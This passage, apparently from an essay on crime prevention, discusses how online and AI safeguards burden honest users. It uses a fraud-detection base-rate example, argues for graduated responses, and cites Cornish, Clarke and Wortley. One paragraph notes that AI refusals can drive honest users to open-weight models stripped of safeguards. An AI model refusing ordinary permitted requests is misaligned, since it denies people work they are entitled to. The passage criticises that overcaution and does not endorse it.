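Most people affected by a safeguard have done nothing wrong. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are fraudsters, and its detection system flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 fraudsters and about a million honest people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will belong to fraudsters. The provider could not justify closing all of these accounts, and its investigators could not examine them all.

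The provider can reduce disruption to honest users by matching its response to its confidence that an account is being misused. A flagged user might first be asked about the purpose of the request or limited in sending bulk messages, and lose the account only after further evidence. Banks can do the same by delaying only large payments to new recipients, which most customers make rarely. Honest users can usually tolerate a short delay, which may be enough to disrupt a fraud that depends on speed.

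Cornish and Clarke raise a similar concern about controls imposed because of a minority. They argue that the benefit has to be weighed against the cost and the effect on the majority, who can regulate their own behaviour. They also partly accept Wortley's warning that obtrusive controls can provoke the reactions they were meant to prevent. In AI, honest users who tire of refusals may move to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. They would do no harm there, but they would help make such models popular and easy to use, which would make it easier for offenders to switch to them.

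The burden also depends on which step a measure targets. Office workers often write urgent emails about payments, so a provider that blocked every request for one would annoy thousands of them for each fraudster it stopped. But very few honest people need to move a stranger's money through their own account within the hour. If two steps are equally necessary to the offender, it is better to block the one that honest people seldom take.
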